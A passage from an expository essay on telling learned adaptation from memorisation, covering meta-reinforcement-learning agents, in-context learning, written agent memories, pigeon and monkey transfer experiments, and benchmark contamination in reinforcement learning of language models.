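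The third option is a written memory. The software around a language model saves notes as text and adds some of them to later prompts. People can read and edit these notes, which they can hardly do with a hidden state.

### Recurrent agents in 2016

In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained small recurrent networks on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between slot-machine arms with unknown odds. In the simplest version, each of two arms had its own payout probability, drawn at random for every episode of 100 choices. After 20,000 training episodes, the researchers froze the weights and ran 300 new episodes, clearing the hidden state before each one. The networks lost less reward than two standard hand-designed algorithms, Thompson sampling and UCB, but more than Gittins indices, the optimal method. The researchers used half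 of the test episodes to pick the best five of 100 training configurations and reported scores on the other half, which kept the selection from inflating the result.

Removing the reward from the network's inputs reduced performance to chance. This is expected if the agent identifies the better arm from feedback, because nothing else in the input distinguishes one bandit from another.

The learned procedure suited the training problems. In another set of bandits, the two arms were linked, so that if one gave a reward with probability 0.75, the other did so with probability 0.25. Agents trained on linked arms did well on new linked bandits, including some with reward probabilities outside those in training. They did worse than other agents on bandits with independent arms, because the procedure they had learned relied on the link.

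Wang and colleagues also adapted an experiment that Harlow had run with monkeys in 1949. In each episode the agent saw the same two photographs up to ten times, with their left and right positions varying at random. Choosing one photograph always earned a reward of 1, and choosing the other always earned −1. The training photographs came from a set of 1,000, and the test used a separate set of 1,000. A successfully trained agent guessed on the first trial and always picked the rewarded photograph from the second trial on, whether or not its guess had been right. With the better of two network designs and the best settings, 43% of training runs reached this level.

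In the same month, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, tested the idea on mazes that the agent saw from the inside. They trained on 1,000 combinations of layout and target position and tested on 1,000 others. The agent played each training maze twice and kept its hidden state between the two episodes, so it could remember the target's location. The hidden state was reset only when the maze changed. In the test, the agent had five episodes per maze, and some mazes were larger than any in training. The table gives the average length of successful paths, in steps:

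| Episode in the same maze | 5 × 5 mazes | 9 × 9 mazes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.4 | 180.1 |
| 2 | 39.1 | 151.8 |
| 3 | 42.6 | 169.3 |
| 4 | 43.5 | 162.3 |
| 5 | 43.9 | 169.3 |

The agent reached the target in over 99% of first episodes in the small mazes, so its weights already contained a general way of searching. The drop from 52.4 to 39.1 steps in the second episode comes from what it remembered about that maze. After the second episode, the paths got slightly longer, perhaps because training had never included a third. Duan and colleagues also saw the agent sometimes forget the target and start searching again. Their figures come from the best of several training runs, and results varied greatly between runs.

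### In-context reinforcement learning

When a transformer learns this way, researchers call it in-context reinforcement learning. Some recent experiments test whether the frozen network has acquired a known learning algorithm. In *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (2026), a transformer trained only on random environments had to cross a 3 × 3 grid with a cliff. Its policy depended on a short list of numbers that all started at zero. After every 20 steps, the transformer used those steps to produce a new list. After 100 updates, the agent reached the goal in every episode and needed 4.56 steps on average, against an optimum of 4.50. To two decimals, this matched the result from SARSA, a standard algorithm that revises its estimate of each action's value from experience.

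The grid is tiny, but memorising is an unlikely explanation because the transformer received each position and action as a random code, so it couldn't have recognised the grid from training. *From Policy Evaluation to Off-Policy Control* (2026) reports a broader test on 512 unseen environments. After 20,000 steps of interaction, frozen transformers earned returns close to those of their teacher, Q-learning, which is another way of estimating the value of actions.

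Results on larger tasks are harder to interpret. In *Vintix II*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer with 928 million weights on 209 tasks from ten domains, including robot hands, driving and building heating. The network learned by imitation, predicting what an expert would do from records of behaviour of varying quality, with rewards. They held out 46 tasks from the same domains, up from 15 for the 2025 version.

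The researchers tested it in two ways. In the prompted test, the context contained up to 2,500 steps of expert behaviour on the new task. In the other, the context started empty and filled as the agent acted. On a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is the expert, prompted scores on held-out tasks reached 102 in driving, 100 and 92 in two control domains, and 78 in managing energy use. Starting with an empty context worked about as well in eight of the ten domains, but less well for robot arms and two-handed manipulation.

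A high prompted score is evidence of imitation, because the prompt contains the expert's actions. The empty-context test is closer to reinforcement learning, but an average score doesn't measure how much the agent learned during the test. In four domains, the agent was already near the expert's level in its first episode on training tasks. If the same is true of the held-out tasks in those domains, some of which differ from the training tasks only in physical settings, the agent may have had little left to learn. Polubarov and colleagues conclude that such models are good at exploiting what is in their context but still limited at exploring.

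### Memorising whole tasks

An agent built to adapt can also fail to adapt. If it can recognise every training task and recall the solution, it has no reason to use feedback, and its weights may never come to process feedback properly. Yin, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning without Memorization*, define the extreme case as

$$I(\hat y^*; D \mid x^*, \theta) = 0.$$

Here *D* is the set of examples the network receives for a new task, $x^*$ is the question, $\hat y^*$ is its answer and θ is what the network learned in training. *I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. A value of zero means the network would give the same answer whatever examples it received.

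In one of Yin and colleagues' supervised-learning tasks, a network must estimate how far an object on a table has turned from its reference position. Each object has its own reference position, so the network needs examples of an unfamiliar object to estimate its rotation. But with only 50 training objects, the network can memorise all their reference positions. On 15 new objects, a network that adapts through a summary of the examples, without changing its weights, had an average squared error of 8.48. Adding a penalty for storing information in the weights reduced the error to 2.89.

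Yin and colleagues saw a starker failure with handwritten characters. The network received one example of each of 20 characters, each labelled with a number, and had to give the numbers for new drawings. Experimenters normally reassign the numbers for every task. When each character kept the same number throughout training, a standard method scored 7.8% on new characters, where guessing would give 5%. With the penalty, it scored 83.3%. This method adapts by changing its weights slightly, so the problem isn't confined to networks with fixed weights.

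A network that has memorised its training tasks can still pass a test on new pictures from those tasks. In the object experiment, it would recognise a familiar object in a new position. Only a test on new tasks shows that it has not learned to adapt. Training error can be misleading, since the networks that memorised the objects had lower training errors than those that adapted.

Reassigning answers works because no single function can then solve every training task. *Meta-Regularization by Enforcing Mutual-Exclusiveness* (2021) gives the same explanation and adds that such sets of tasks take a lot of work to design and can't always be made. In an example from Yin and colleagues, a doctor's prescriptions can't be shuffled among symptoms.

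Wang and colleagues chose the rewarded photograph at random in each episode, so their recurrent agent gained nothing by remembering which photograph had been rewarded in an earlier one. Duan and colleagues, by contrast, trained their recurrent agent on mazes with fixed targets. The agent could in principle have recognised a maze from its walls and recalled where to go, so the 1,000 separate test mazes were essential to rule this out.

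### Why limited training favours adaptation

An agent may do better on new levels if it can adapt, even when its task never changes during an episode. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, illustrate this with a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can look through every window, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map. In the training zoos the robot learns to read every map perfectly, so it stops looking through windows. If it then reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, looking through windows would have worked better, but the robot could not have learned this from its training rewards.

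The map always shows where the otters are. The uncertainty comes from the robot's limited experience of maps. Ghosh and colleagues describe this by treating the environment itself as unknown. Let *D* be what the agent has seen in training, and let $P(M \mid D)$ be the probability of each environment *M* that could have produced it. The expected test return of a policy is then

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\big[J_M(\pi)\big],$$

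where $J_M(\pi)$ is its return in environment *M*. The agent can't observe which *M* it is in, but what happens during the episode provides evidence. A policy that uses this evidence can therefore earn more than one that ignores it.

A guessing game demonstrated the effect. The agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and guesses what it is until it gets the answer right, losing a point for each wrong guess. A DQN agent learned the training pictures, but when it misread a new picture, it repeated the same wrong guess at every step. Two variants with identical training scores did better, one by guessing at random after an error and the other by working through the labels in order of likelihood.

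Suppose the evidence from training makes a picture a shirt with probability 0.64 and a coat with probability 0.36. An agent that always says "shirt" never finishes 36% of such games. One that tries shirt and then coat needs 0.64 × 1 + 0.36 × 2 = 1.36 guesses on average. Without memory, the agent can't eliminate anything, so its best option is to choose at random at every step. If it says "shirt" with probability *s*, it needs on average

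$$\frac{0.64}{s} + \frac{0.36}{1-s}$$

guesses. This is smallest when the two probabilities are proportional to the square roots of 0.64 and 0.36, or 4/7 and 3/7, and it comes to 1.96. Memory therefore saves 0.6 guesses per picture. Irpan and Song's principle holds throughout this game, since naming the right label is optimal for every picture. Adaptation still helps because the agent doesn't know the right label.

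The experiments on Procgen support only part of the argument. Ghosh and colleagues trained four policies on overlapping samples of the 200 training levels, penalised disagreement between them, and combined them into one. The combined policy clearly beat PPO on unseen levels in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and did about as well in Bigfish. When PPO had only 50 mazes to train on, its test return fell below that of the untrained policy during training, which the combined policy avoided. Their method is designed for policies without memory, so the results show that taking uncertainty into account helps, but they provide much less evidence about adapting within an episode. The argument is also weaker when there are more training levels, because the agent has less to be uncertain about.

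### The case against freezing

If the best behaviour on a new level involves adapting, it seems odd to forbid weight changes. This strengthens the case for scoring agents while they learn, and for the continual learning that Behdin and colleagues advocate. Memory can only partly replace weight changes. The transformer in *Vintix II* takes in sequences of about 4,000 steps and drops the oldest step when its context is full. A frozen learning procedure may also work badly on changes unlike those in training, as it did for the agents that expected linked arms.

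The usual reply, that people can audit a frozen policy, is weaker for an agent with memory. *Physical AI*, a survey of robotics by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), notes that new weights require validation before release, while a robot's memory can change without any change to its weights. This is convenient, but an auditor who tests a robot with an empty memory has not tested it after a month of accumulated notes. Freezing the weights fixes how the agent responds to each possible history, and an audit can cover only some of those histories. Freezing does guarantee that clearing the memory restores the agent that the auditor tested.

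An experimenter can partly satisfy both sides by letting the main agent keep learning while frozen copies of it play held-out tasks, much as the test worker did in the random-reward mazes. The main agent's rewards then measure how well it learns while it acts, and the copies' scores show what it has learned so far.

### Separating prior skill from learning during the test

An average over a whole test run combines what the agent knew at the start with what it learned during the run. Suppose each test block consists of five choices between the same two new pictures. One picture always gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, and in 90% of blocks the brighter one gives the reward. The first agent always picks the brighter picture. The second ignores brightness and guesses on the first choice, then repeats any choice that was rewarded and switches after any that wasn't. Both average 0.9 per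 choice. A third agent starts with the brighter picture and then uses the rewards as the second does.

| Expected score per trial | Picks the brighter | Follows rewards | Does both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Trials 2 to 5 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| All five trials | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.98 |
| All five, memory cleared before each trial | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| All five, agent sees random rewards | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.58 |

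The first trial measures skill before any feedback. It is most informative when the experimenter also has first-trial scores from training tasks. An agent that is nearly perfect on training tasks but at chance on held-out tasks has probably memorised the training tasks. Yin and colleagues diagnosed memorisation this way. If the agent scores well on both, it has a rule that needs no feedback. Animal researchers use a related method, unrewarded probe trials.

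The curve over later trials shows whether the agent improves, but the agent may do better because later trials are easier or because it has seen the pictures before, regardless of the rewards they gave. Clearing the memory removes everything the agent has picked up during the test. In Duan and colleagues' small mazes, clearing it between the first and second episodes should bring the length of the second path back to about 52 steps.

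Shuffling the rewards is more selective. The agent sees rewards from unrelated trials, or rewards set by coin toss as in the last row of the table, while the experimenter scores its actual choices. An agent that learns from rewards should get worse, but a maze agent that remembers seeing the target might not. Shuffling rewards is better here than removing them, because a network may malfunction without an input it has always had. Shuffled rewards can still disrupt an agent that has never encountered inconsistent feedback, so a drop in score shows that the agent uses the rewards but not how well it uses them.

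### Tests of written memories

If an agent's memory is written, an experimenter can save the notes at any point and test them on tasks that did not contribute to them. In *Is One Score Enough?*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for eight memory configurations. A language model with fixed weights worked through a stream of tasks and updated its notes after each one. The researchers then measured its performance on held-out tasks with the final notes.

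The table shows the percentage of tasks that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, solved with and without G-Memory, which organises past experience into a graph.

| Tasks | Stream, no memory | Stream, G-Memory | Held-out, no memory | Held-out, G-Memory | Held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (HumanEval) | 81.8 | 83.3 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 32 |
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 68.6 | 73.6 | 67.5 | 68.6 | 280 |
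| Software interfaces (APIBench) | 64.5 | 80.8 | 67.8 | 67.5 | 120 |
| Engineering questions (MMLU-Pro) | 50.3 | 51.5 | 50.0 | 57.3 | 96 |
| Physics questions (MMLU-Pro) | 65.6 | 68.9 | 69.0 | 68.2 | 129 |
| Household tasks in a text world (ALFWorld) | 52.9 | 62.9 | 75.0 | 70.8 | 24 |

On APIBench, a 16-point gain on the stream disappeared on the held-out tasks. Of the 44 combinations of method and task set that Dong and colleagues tested with this model, 39 improved on the stream, but only 18 of those also improved on the held-out tasks. In Engineering, by contrast, all eight configurations improved on both.

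Many of the individual differences could be due to chance, so the overall pattern is more convincing than any single row. The formula for independent test levels gives a margin of error of about ±28 points for 24 tasks and ±8 for 280. For three of the task sets, the held-out tasks also came from a different part of the original dataset, which may explain why the model without memory did so much better on held-out household tasks than on the stream.

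Extra attempts explain some of the largest gains on the stream. ExpeL raised the household score from 52.9% to 79.3% when it could try each task up to three times, but only to 59.3% with a single attempt. If each attempt independently had a 52.9% chance of success, a model without memory would solve about 90% of tasks within three attempts. On the held-out household tasks, both versions of ExpeL did worse than the model without memory.

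Another result suggests that the notes did not merely store the stream's answers. When Dong and colleagues gave the model each task again immediately after it had updated its notes on that task, accuracy often rose by less than 5 points and sometimes fell. A lookup table would have done much better. Many of the notes apparently captured neither the particular answer nor a general lesson in a form the model could use. The benefit of useful notes did not always last either. As the model added more notes, it increasingly failed tasks it had solved earlier.

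Relevant notes can also do harm when the situation has changed. In *MemHarness*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with seven billion weights by reinforcement learning and compared ways of using stored experience. The model completed 76.4% of ALFWorld tasks without a memory, but only 52.0% and 54.5% with two existing memory systems that insert notes unchanged. When training also taught it to compare each note with its present situation and rewrite or reject it, success rose to 85.2%. This gain depended on training the weights, so a frozen model wouldn't get it just by receiving the notes. Unchanged notes don't always hurt, since in WebShop, a simulated online shop, another system that inserts them reached 72.6%, compared with 66.1% for reinforcement learning alone and 75.6% for the version that rewrites them.

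## Transfer tests with animals

Decades before the experiments described so far, psychologists asked whether animals trained with food rewards had learned a rule or memorised examples. They cannot freeze an animal's brain, return it to an earlier state or copy it for testing, so every test trial may also teach the animal something.

### Testing an animal that keeps learning

The basic test is to show the animal something it has never seen, such as a new picture. If responding to the picture brings food, the animal can start learning about it at once, so experimenters score only the first encounter. If they have enough pictures, they never show one twice.

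Experimenters also use probe trials, occasional trials with no food. In *Discrimination of Complex Human Behavior by Pigeons (Columba livia) and Humans*, pigeons pecked at videos of people dancing or practising martial arts. In the rewarded category, food arrived at unpredictable moments while the video played, so eating could affect how fast a bird pecked. The experimenters withheld food on 12 of the 48 trials in that category and used only those 12 to measure the peck rate for that category.

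If new pictures never bring food, a bird can learn to ignore them, and its score will fall even if it knows the rule. In *Digital embryos*, a study of how pigeons sort artificial shapes, four birds stopped pecking altogether when new shapes brought no feedback. The experimenters then gave food for every answer to a new shape, right or wrong. This kept the birds working without favouring either answer, but it also rewarded their mistakes. Pigeons also tend to be wary of anything unfamiliar, and *Macphail (1987) Revisited* warns that this alone could explain much of an initial drop in accuracy. A poor score on new pictures is therefore weaker evidence of memorising in a pigeon than in a network with frozen weights.

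### Pigeons sorting photographs

In 1964 Herrnstein and Loveland trained pigeons to peck a key only when they saw a photograph with people in it. The birds learned quickly, and they also responded correctly to new photographs. Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable (1976), in *Natural Concepts in Pigeons*, repeated the experiment with trees, water and one particular woman as targets instead of people in general.

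Each of the 11 pigeons worked with one target. About half of the 80 slides in a session showed the target. While a target slide was on the screen, pecking earned food at irregular intervals averaging 30 seconds. Pecking at other slides earned nothing and could keep them on the screen for longer. Many of the pictures were hard to classify. The water was sometimes a small puddle, and the slides without trees included a stick of celery and a vine climbing a wall.

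Most sessions drew their slides from a pool of 500 to 700. After about 75 of these sessions, the experimenters ran ten with only new slides. For each target slide they counted only the pecks before the first food, so food earned on a slide could not affect its own score. They then compared every target slide with every other slide in the session:

$$p = \frac{U}{n_+ n_-}$$

Here $n_+$ is the number of target slides, $n_-$ is the number of other slides, and *U* is the number of pairs in which the bird pecked faster at the target. A bird that pecks faster at every target slide than at any other slide has a *p* of 1, and one that pecks without regard to the target has a *p* of about 0.5. On new slides, the average of the birds' median scores was 0.85 for trees, 0.79 for water and 0.79 for the woman. These scores were no different from those in training sessions, which mixed old and new slides.

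### How much a pigeon can memorise

By the time of the test, a bird had seen each slide in the training pool about ten times. In 1984 Vaughan and Greene showed that pigeons can come close to learning several hundred photographs one by one. They chose 160 pictures at random to be rewarded and 160 to be unrewarded, and their pigeons learned to tell the two groups apart even though no rule separated them.

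In *Capacity and limits of associative memory in pigeons*, Cook, Levison and colleagues (2005) tested two pigeons over more than 700 sessions. They assigned each picture at random to a left or right response and kept adding pictures. At the end, one bird was still choosing correctly 73% of the time. If it knew a share *k* of the answers and guessed the rest, then $k + (1-k)/2 = 0.73$, so it knew about 46% of the answers.

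A high score on hundreds of familiar tree photographs is not enough to show that a pigeon has learned a general idea of trees, because Vaughan and Greene's results show that pigeons can remember that many photographs. The random-reward mazes showed a similar capacity for memorisation in neural networks. The pigeons trained on trees may still have learned a general rule, but the evidence for it has to come from their scores on new photographs.

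High scores on new slides don't rule out a "soft" lookup table like the maze agent's, because a bird could copy the answer for the most similar photograph it remembers. Close matches were probably common, since the same photographer took all the pictures, including many of the same woman over about a year. Herrnstein and colleagues made copying harder by including slides without water that were blue, smooth or shiny.

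### Same or different

Resemblance to remembered pictures helps an animal much less when the correct answer depends on the relation between two pictures. Katz, Wright and Bodily (2007), in *Issues in the Comparative Cognition of Abstract-Concept Learning*, describe experiments on whether animals can judge two pictures to be the same or different. A pigeon first pecks a picture 20 times. A second picture and a white rectangle then appear below it. The bird earns food by pecking the second picture if the two match and the rectangle if they don't. Monkeys do a similar task by touching instead of pecking.

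Training starts with eight pictures, which make 8 matching pairs and 56 non-matching ones. With 256 pictures there are 65,536 possible pairs, but a bird could get them all right by memorising only the 256 matching pairs and pecking the rectangle, for "different", on the rest. Vaughan and Greene's pigeons learned more items than that. Such a bird would call every new pair different, which is correct half the time.

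After the animals had learned a set, the experimenters tested them for six sessions, each with 90 familiar trials and 10 trials using new pictures. Goodman (2011) reports in *Same/Different Reversal Learning in Pigeons (Columba livia)* that the new trials were rewarded with food in the same way as the familiar ones. No new picture reappeared during the test, so a bird could not use what it had learned about that picture on later trials. The experimenters then doubled the training set and repeated the cycle, up to 128 pictures for monkeys and 1,024 for pigeons.

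Wright and Kelly (2017), in *Comparative approaches to same/different abstract-concept learning*, compare the monkeys and pigeons with two members of the crow family, Clark's nutcrackers and black-billed magpies:

| Species | Correct on new pictures after training on 8 | Training pictures needed to do as well on new pictures as on familiar ones |
|---|---|---|
| Rhesus monkey | 50% | 128 |
| Capuchin monkey | 50% | 128 |
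| Pigeon | 50% | 256 |
| Clark's nutcracker | 66% | 128 |
| Black-billed magpie | Close to the nutcrackers | 128 |

By the time monkeys and pigeons scored equally on new and familiar pictures, they were correct on 80% to 85% of trials. Earlier, after training on 64 and 128 pictures, the pigeons did better than chance on new pictures but worse than on familiar ones. Katz and colleagues regard such partial transfer as inconclusive, because an animal might be applying the rule on some trials or relying on resemblance throughout. They accept only equal scores as full evidence of the concept. This standard is demanding and hard to verify for a single animal, since the margin of error for 60 new trials is about ±18 percentage points by the formula used earlier for game levels. Averages over several animals are more reliable.

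The improvement could have come from long practice instead of more pictures, so the experimenters kept another group of pigeons on the original eight. These birds took the same tests at the same stages and never did better than chance on new pictures. More pictures therefore helped the pigeons generalise, as more levels helped the CoinRun agents. The control group's results also show that the tests, with 420 new pairs in all, did not teach pigeons the rule. The result for the single rhesus monkey kept on eight pictures is harder to explain, because its scores on new pictures rose in the second and third tests, then fell back to chance in the fourth.

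The numbers in the table depend on the training procedure. In *Concept Learning Carryover Effects From the Initial Training Set in Pigeons*, Nakamura, Wright and colleagues found that pigeons that started with 32 pictures learned as quickly as those that started with eight. They also did better on new pictures than the eight-picture group did after its training set had grown to 32. Starting with very few pictures may encourage a habit of memorising that later slows the birds down.

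In a related task, a pigeon sees a sample picture and has to choose which of two others matches it. Wright made 12 displays from drawings of an apple, a duck and grapes, trained pigeons on six of them and tested them on the other six. A bird that had learned "if the sample is a duck, choose the duck" should pass this test, because all the drawings are familiar. Birds that had pecked the sample once or not at all failed, so they had apparently memorised whole displays. Birds that had to peck the sample 20 times did as well with new drawings as in training, although they had trained with only three drawings. A large training set is therefore not always necessary.

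Some psychologists doubt that pigeons understand sameness. Gentner, Shao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning same and different relations*, write that pigeons can match a sample but cannot pass the same/different task with two items. This is hard to reconcile with the results from pigeons trained on 256 pictures. The objection is stronger against experiments with large arrays, such as 16 symbols that are all alike or all different, because an animal can respond to how varied the display looks.

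Gentner and colleagues prefer a harder test, in which an animal that sees two identical objects must choose another identical pair over a mismatched one. Rhesus macaques that had passed a same/different task were still at chance on this test after more than 10,000 trials. An animal can therefore apply a rule to new pictures but be unable to use the same relation in a new kind of problem.

### Harlow's learning sets

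In Harlow's 1949 experiment, which Wang and colleagues later adapted for recurrent networks, rhesus monkeys chose between two objects, one of which always earned food, and got a new pair after a few trials. The rule they had to learn was how to work out which object in each new pair earned food.

As with the networks, even an experienced monkey can only guess on the first trial, because nothing about two new objects reveals which one earns food. The second trial measures how well it uses the outcome of that guess. A monkey that had only memorised the answers to earlier problems would still choose correctly only 50% of the time on this trial.

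Harlow gave his monkeys 344 problems. According to *Role of Reinforcement in Discrimination Learning Set in Monkeys* (Medin, 1972), they chose correctly on 52% of second trials in the first eight problems and on more than 90% in the last 112. *Structure learning in action* describes this as learning the structure that all the problems share, which lets the monkeys quickly find the rewarded object in each one.

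The average for second trials can hide a simple habit. A monkey that always chooses its favourite object will be right on every second trial after a rewarded choice and wrong on every one after an unrewarded choice, so it will also average about 50%. Early in training, monkeys did better after a rewarded first choice. Later they usually did better after an unrewarded one, which means they had learned to abandon an object that had not been rewarded.

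Harlow thought this general ability had replaced specific memories, and he doubted that his monkeys would do much better than chance on the first trial of an old problem. Later experiments that Medin reviews show that monkeys remember far more than he expected. In one, the experimenters unintentionally repeated 90 problems after a month, and the monkeys beat chance on the first trials. In another, monkeys worked through the same 100 problems every 20 days and got 83% of first trials right by the sixth round. Monkeys that already had a learning set also remembered individual problems well a day later. An animal can therefore have both a general method and a store of remembered examples. Experimenters can measure the method with second trials on new problems and the store with first trials on old ones.

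Variety mattered here too, though the evidence is mixed. After 2,000 trials on just six problems, Riopelle's monkeys did no better on new problems than monkeys without that training. But in another of Riopelle's experiments, four objects were enough. Each object was correct in some problems and wrong in others, so memorising a fixed answer for each object was useless. Experimenters created the same situation for neural networks by reassigning the numbers of handwritten characters. Riopelle and Moon later found that changing the answers isn't always sufficient. Monkeys that mostly saw repeated objects, with the rewarded one chosen at random, did worse on new problems than monkeys that had seen new objects every time.

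Learning sets may also require less abstraction than they seem to. Medin argues that a monkey could carry over its response to expected rewards from one problem to similar ones, without forming an explicit strategy. The second-trial scores show that something general carried over between problems, but they don't show whether it was an explicit strategy or this response to expected rewards.

### Unknown histories

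Like tests of artificial agents, all these experiments compare performance on familiar and held-out examples. An animal's score on its first encounter with each new picture resembles a zero-shot test, but by the time it sees the last new picture, it has already learned from the others.

A larger difference is that nobody has a full record of what an animal learned before the experiment. All 11 pigeons that sorted pictures of trees, water and the woman had worked in similar experiments with other pictures. Herrnstein and colleagues saw no apparent effect of this earlier training, but they couldn't know what the birds had learned outside the laboratory. A pigeon may have seen thousands of trees, so a new photograph of a tree is new to it only in a limited sense. Leopards were also new only in a limited sense to the pretrained image network in the attention experiment.

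A control group can partly address this problem. The pigeons that stayed on eight pictures presumably had much the same background as those whose sets grew, so earlier experience alone can't explain why only one group learned to judge new pictures.

Comparisons between species are less secure because the animals' earlier experience may differ. Wright and Kelly caught their nutcrackers in the wild, and such birds can have long lives that are largely undocumented. *Clark's Nutcrackers (Nucifraga columbiana) Flexibly Adapt Caching Behavior to a Cooperative Context*, for example, describes 14 wild-caught nutcrackers of unknown age that had spent at least seven years in a laboratory. Wright and Kelly first suspected that their nutcrackers scored 66% after eight pictures because the species has a specialised memory for hidden seeds. When magpies, which depend much less on stored food, did equally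 well, Wright and Kelly attributed the skill to the way both species' brains had evolved. Experience before capture could also have contributed. To rule it out, an experimenter would have to raise both species in the laboratory with the same experience, which is far harder than training two networks from random weights on the same levels.

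## Split tests for language models trained by reinforcement learning

Language models have unknown histories too. In pretraining, before reinforcement learning begins, a developer trains the model to predict text from much of the public internet. Even if an experimenter carefully splits a set of mathematics problems into training and test problems, the pretraining text may already have included the test problems and their solutions.

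### Learning from checkable answers

The standard method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes a solution to a problem, and a program compares the final answer with an answer key and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. The policy is the set of probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens (words or parts of words).

Most of the experiments below use an algorithm called GRPO. The model writes a group of solutions to the same problem, and a solution with reward $r_i$ gets the advantage

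$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If 4 of 16 solutions are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct solution gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, the rewards are all the same and the model learns nothing from that problem. The model isn't shown the answer key, and training can only change how likely it is to write solutions it has already generated.

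### Random rewards that raised test scores

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba with about seven billion weights, by rewarding its solutions on a coin toss instead of checking the answers. Unlike in the random-reward mazes, every solution got a fresh toss, so there was nothing to memorise. The model's score on MATH-500, a popular set of 500 test problems, still rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when it was rewarded for correct answers.

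The gains were largely confined to the Qwen family. With random rewards, Llama models from Meta and OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI mostly did not improve or got worse. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the training data for all these models was collected, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score changed by only −0.4 to +4.5 points with rewards that ignored correctness or favoured wrong answers.

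Shao and colleagues found that this model often writes Python code while solving a problem, even though it can't run the code. Before training, it did so in 65% of its answers. Of those answers, 60.9% were correct, compared with 28.0% of the rest. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to over 90%. Averaged over the kinds of reward, 58.3% of the total gain came from problems on which the model had switched from words to code. Making the model begin its answers with "Let's solve this using Python" before any training raised its score by 15 points.

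The starting score also depends heavily on the prompt. Chat models usually receive each question inside a template, a fixed wrapper of extra text. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found that the untrained model did much better without it:

| Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Untrained, usual prompt | 49.4 |
| Untrained, made to begin with Python | 64.4 |
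| Trained with random rewards | 70.8 |
| Untrained, no chat template | 72.2 |
| Trained with rewards for particular wrong answers | 73.5 |
| Trained with correct rewards | 78.5 |

The 72.2 comes from Wu and colleagues and the other figures from Shao and colleagues, but the two groups report similar scores for the untrained model with a template (50.6 and 49.4). Random rewards therefore brought the model roughly to the level it could already reach without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise a similar objection to several papers of this kind, arguing that a claimed gain in reasoning should at least exceed what better prompting achieves without further training.

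Better prompting doesn't explain where the 72.2% itself comes from. The model might be good at mathematics, or it might remember the test.

### Completing truncated problems

Wu and colleagues audited the models by showing them only the first part of each test problem. They counted how often a model reproduced the rest word for word, and how often its continuation contained the correct answer. The table shows the results when the models saw the first 60% of each problem, without a chat template:

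| Test set | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B completes (%) | Llama3.1-8B completes (%) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6 | 3.8 | 53.6 |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2 | 0 | 43.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0 | 0 | 13.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minerva Math | 272 | 0.4 | 0 | 2.9 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 100 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |

The Qwen models completed more than half of the problems in MATH-500 but none in the two sets from 2025. A model can't use mathematical ability to deduce the exact wording of the second half of a problem, so this is very strong evidence that the text of MATH-500 was in Qwen's pretraining data. The models also produced coherent solutions when given only part of a problem, so the data may have included worked solutions.

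The completion rates are better evidence than the answer rates. Llama3.1-8B correctly answered only 2.4% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, but it solved just 1.6% of the complete ones, so it would have failed whether or not the problems were in its training data. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, a version trained to follow instructions, solved 43.6% of the complete problems and still correctly answered 15.0% of the truncated ones. Some of those answers may be guessable from the first part of the problem, or some of the problems may also have been in Llama's pretraining data.

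An audit can also miss contamination if it tests a model only after further training. Qwen3-14B-Base, a later model that had only been pretrained, completed 43.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, while the version with further training completed only 7.4%. The further training probably changed how the model responds to an unfinished question rather than erasing all those problems from its weights. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) likewise reports that contamination detectors mostly gave lower scores after reinforcement learning than before. Auditors should therefore test the base model where they can. Wu, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, recommend a contamination screen as part of a minimum standard for this kind of research.

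### Newly generated arithmetic

The truncation test shows that a model has seen a problem before. It does not show that the model recalls the answer when it solves the whole problem, or that random rewards work by drawing out memorised answers. To test these two claims, Wu and colleagues needed problems that could not have been in the pretraining data. They wrote a generator that combines whole numbers up to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, into long arithmetic expressions. They generated 1,000 five-step problems and 1,000 ten-step problems, and from each set they used 700 for training and held out 300.

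The answers often have many decimal places, so an all-or-nothing reward would almost never pay out. For a model's answer *a* and the true answer *b*, they used

$$r = 1 - 0.5\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right),$$

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the true answer is 8,586 and the model writes 8,500, it loses the full 0.5 for absolute error but only 0.005 for relative error, and earns 0.495.

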